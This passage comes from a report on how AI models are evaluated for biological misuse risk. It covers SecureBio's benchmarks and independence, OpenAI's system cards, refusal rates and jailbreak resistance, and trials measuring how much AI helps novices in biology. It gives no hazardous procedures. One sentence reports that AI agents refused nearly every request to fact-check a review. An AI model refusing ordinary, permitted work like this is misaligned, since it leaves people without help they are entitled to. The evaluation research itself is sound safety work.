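The BioTIER tiers are also meant to guide developers. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove Catastrophe Avoidance material from training data, so that the model never learns it, and also train the model to refuse questions about it. The lists of dangerous topics that SecureBio gave to several AI companies in 2025 serve the same purpose. Filtering training data is attractive for open-weight models because it does not depend on refusals or outside filters, which the developer can no longer control. However, the BioRiskEval study of biological AI models found that leaving hazardous data out of training did not reliably prevent hazardous capabilities.

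For dual-use research, Marshall and colleagues recommend giving access to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. They acknowledge that people can share or fake credentials, that institutions differ in how well they monitor their staff, and that confirming who someone is does not reveal what they intend. Other fields verify users by their institution, but nobody has systematically done this for AI and biosecurity.

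SecureBio also has funding for research on operational security. In its review of 2025, SecureBio wrote that people in the field were starting to look at all layers of protection together instead of relying on one refusal score. The GPT-6.2 Astra assessment supports this approach, since the production versions had a 100% refusal rate even though one layer was weak.

### How independent is the evaluator?

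SecureBio licenses its tests to several of the companies whose models it assesses, and it asks the developer to cover the costs of some assessments. It also depends on developers for early access to their models. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it judges.

SecureBio's published rules address part of this problem. SecureBio says that it never accepts funding that depends on the results, and that every public report discloses whether the developer paid. It controls the analysis and wording of its reports. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material from its reports and says whether the cuts materially affect the conclusions.

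SecureBio also keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it shares, which would suggest that the shared questions had leaked into training data. When it holds and runs a test for a developer, it does not give the developer the answers. Its contracts forbid companies from training their models on any of the questions.

Many of these practices follow AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent assessments. It requires evaluators to have enough access to a model, minimise conflicts of interest, choose their own methods and describe those methods openly. SecureBio is a member of the forum and helped write the standard, and its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra reviews its assessment against AEF-1. Because the standard is public, outsiders can point out when an evaluator breaks a promise to follow it, but SecureBio's review of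 its own work is not an outside audit.

The rules guard better against direct pressure from developers than against SecureBio's wish to keep them as customers. A developer that dislikes a report could let its licence lapse or invite another evaluator next time, without asking SecureBio to change anything. The BioTIER paper says that several AI firms helped pay for the benchmark's development, but does not name them. It declares no conflict of interest, even though the benchmark ranks AI firms' models. It also says that funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the writing, and did not review the manuscript. Naming the firms would let readers check whether the rankings favoured them.

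To its credit, SecureBio has published three findings unwelcome to OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol's modest BioTIER score, the 15-point fall in GPT-5.5's refusals, and the fault in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI gave SecureBio's assessment its own section in the GPT-5.6 system card, and the benchmark scores there match SecureBio's published figures. OpenAI reported SecureBio's view that the model could give "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with limited computing experience. This wording is, if anything, stronger than that in SecureBio's own summary. The card also lists the model's limitations in judgement, communication and handling risk.

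However, that section has no BioTIER result. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes the safeguards as its "most robust yet". Readers had to go to SecureBio to learn that the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts. SecureBio ran BioTIER after the limited release, so the result may have come too late for the card.

The GPT-6.2 card describes a separate exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for biological threats from a model without guardrails. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted refusals for high-risk requests after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI may have meant the fault that SecureBio found or a different one. SecureBio says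 it publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. In this case, its summary, which included the 2.1% figure, appeared on 2 December, fifteen days after the model's release.

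## From test scores to real risk, and the other evaluators

When the VCT came out, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". The test measures only whether a model can pick out the correct statements about a laboratory problem. For a high score to mean that more people could cause a catastrophe, novices must also be able to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and follow the advice with their own hands. They need materials, equipment and somewhere to work. They also have to want to cause harm, which no test of a model can measure.

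Because a project fails if any one stage fails, excellent help with one stage may change little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has six stages and someone has a 70% chance of getting through each. They would finish about 12% of the time. A model that raised their chance at one stage to 95% would bring that to only 16%, but a model that raised every stage to 80% would bring it to 26%. Modest help throughout a project could therefore matter more than expert help at one stage.

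Low scores are easier to interpret, because a model that does much worse than experts on laboratory questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. AI companies used to rely on this when arguing that their models were safe. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, published a post in which a senior author of one of the trials described below wrote that this argument no longer works, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and found that models had quickly reached the top of the public benchmarks, but that the implications for risk were uncertain.

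In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers. He covers benchmarks, trials with people, DNA synthesis screening and attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from models, but focuses on how far biosecurity test results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Another review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), makes the same distinction and warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. Mueller and Donoughe also call the link an open question.

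### How much does tacit knowledge protect us?

Many sceptics expect tacit knowledge to stop novices even if a chatbot gives them perfect instructions. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their co-authors estimate how long each takes to learn:

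| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol and spotting common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier, but they argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people acquire. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biology.

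These figures show that basic skills are common, but most of those students had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, so they are weaker evidence about what someone could learn alone and in secret.

Donoughe goes further and argues that even expert tacit knowledge matters less than many think, because scientists overrate how hard it is to write down. His essay doesn't give the data behind this. The argument is also stronger for judgement, which an expert may be able to explain when pressed, than for manual skill.

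### Trials with novices

The best way to settle such arguments is a trial with an internet-only group, which the 2023 studies lacked. RAND ran one in 2024 as a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of attackers. According to *Bioweapons*, an online research summary, 12 teams each spent 80 hours planning a biological attack. The teams with AI did not produce significantly more viable plans than the internet-only teams. With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a very large difference. The exercise also covered only written plans and used models that are now long out of date.

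SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI ran a larger computer-based study in 2025, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices worked on questions from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-science backgrounds did the written tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. The models available included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

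Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Three of SecureBio's own tests show how large the gains were:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| MBCT | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but that number is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

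This is good evidence that AI helps novices answer hard biology questions, but weaker evidence that they understood the answers. On most tests the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with its help, so they would often have done better by copying its answers than by thinking about them. Novices who deferred more to the models did tend to score higher. The written results also come from only ten people.

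The exception among the eight was a virology design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps much of the benefit on the other tasks came from finding and digesting information. But Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to help, so it is hard to be sure.

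Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards and concluded that safeguards hardly reduced misuse. That finding is specific to the models of 2025. A year later, Turner tried to check the facts in his review with AI agents, but nearly every model he used refused, so he finished the checking by hand.

### In the laboratory

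The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks, with four-hour sessions five days a week. Participants had an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols, teaching or outside help. The AI group used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without their usual safety filters.

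The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected more people to succeed, especially with AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without.

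However, nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

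Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The estimate fits a modest benefit best, but it is also consistent with no benefit.

The trial partly supports both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, although experts had expected this to be difficult. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows sterile technique better than text.

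Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial did not test whether anyone could obtain what they needed, or set up a laboratory and run a whole project alone.

### Why the two trials differ

In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner argued that the trial by Zhang and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning, where models are already strong, while the trial by Hong and colleagues measured physical work, where novices still struggle. He concluded that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

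That explanation is only partly right, because many of the laboratory failures began at the computer. SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a method for joining them.

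In the original analysis, 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right pieces succeeded. That 21% rate suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Dividing the 12 successes by 29 instead of 56 gives a success rate at the bench as high as 41%.

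The 41% is an upper estimate because people who got the planning right may also have been more careful at the bench, and those who got it wrong might have failed there anyway. Still, the reanalysis shows that bad advice from the models was part of the problem. The models also handled vague or incomplete questions poorly. Benchmarks avoid this difficulty because experts write clear questions with the necessary details, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask.

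Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but testing it requires another trial. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT, and took four people more than a year to organise. Four frontier models came out during the trial. The METR post therefore proposes trials about twice a year, with benchmarks for each new model in between. Mueller says SecureBio is also studying uplift in the laboratory.

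### Skilled users and automated laboratories

Besides a novice working alone, Turner points to the threat of a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or laboratory robots carry it out. This would remove most of the physical difficulties in the Active Site trial. Neither trial tested this arrangement, and SecureBio's robot experiment covered only a small, routine part of it.

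In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (November 2026), Turner discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. AutoDNA shows that users may need less practical skill, but as Turner notes, it does not show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

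Uplift to experts could matter even more, but it is harder to study. Experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, but they are difficult to recruit, and success in original research is harder to define than success with an established protocol. These studies would also need stricter oversight because the work could be dangerous.

### Measuring abilities beyond experts

When existing tests become too easy for models, Donoughe suggests having the models predict the results of new experiments. OpenAI has tried this on a small scale. Its Bio-Probe test, which Turner describes, uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

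Such a test needs many more results to separate good models from lucky ones. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 of the 21 right almost one time in ten. Researchers also tend to test ideas they expect to work, so a model could do well just by predicting success every time. And once a result is published, later models may learn it in training, so the test needs a steady supply of new experiments.

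Donoughe is also concerned that testing a model alone can mislead, because scientists increasingly work with AI and each corrects the other. The Scale AI and SecureBio study found that a model's score alone can overstate or understate how well novices do with AI. On the MBCT, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the best model alone scored 21.1% and novices with AI scored 27.8%.

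Donoughe expects controlled trials to overestimate what people and AI can do together in some ways and badly underestimate it in others. He therefore wants researchers to study how scientists use AI in their own laboratories and to design safeguards around that behaviour.

### The other evaluators

Several other organisations work on the same problem, often together with SecureBio:

| Organisation | Main contribution | Work with SecureBio |
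|---|---|---|
| RAND | Threat analysis, red-team exercises and tests of AI agents with biological tools | Reanalysed the Active Site trial and helped develop BioTIER's tiers |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Benchmarks of hazardous knowledge | Co-published the VCT |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Research and model testing for government | Built ReproBAIT |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Standards and model testing for government | Gave SecureBio a biology research contract |
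| EU AI Office | Oversight of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI | Commissioned biology tests under a contract in which SecureBio takes part |

RAND pays more attention to how an attack might happen and which tools it would require. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as agents. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose one for a realistic project. The agents could run two biological AI models, though not reliably. Giving the agents more biological detail did not consistently help, so even an expert user might not know how to get the best from them.

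RAND's agents often met refusals or filters, which makes it hard to tell what the closed models could have done. SecureBio can sometimes avoid this problem because developers give it railfree variants. But RAND paid for the study from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so it did not need an AI company's business. Coefficient Giving funds both organisations, and Donoughe has moved from one to the other, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

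CAIS helped create WMDP, an earlier benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers also use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. The VCT, which CAIS and SecureBio developed with 57 virologists, covers practical laboratory problems instead.

Government institutes can take results directly to officials. AISI's chemical and biological team shares findings with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments, according to its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). The UK is setting up a separate AI Biosecurity Lab to use AI for defence against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports up to £300 million for the lab in government funding and company commitments.

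In the United States, SecureBio has briefed CAISI staff working on biological standards, national security officials and a committee that advises on export controls.

SecureBio's distinctive role is to maintain a broad set of private biology tests, run them on unreleased models and publish the results with each model named. It cannot stop a release, so it relies on developers and governments to act on its findings.
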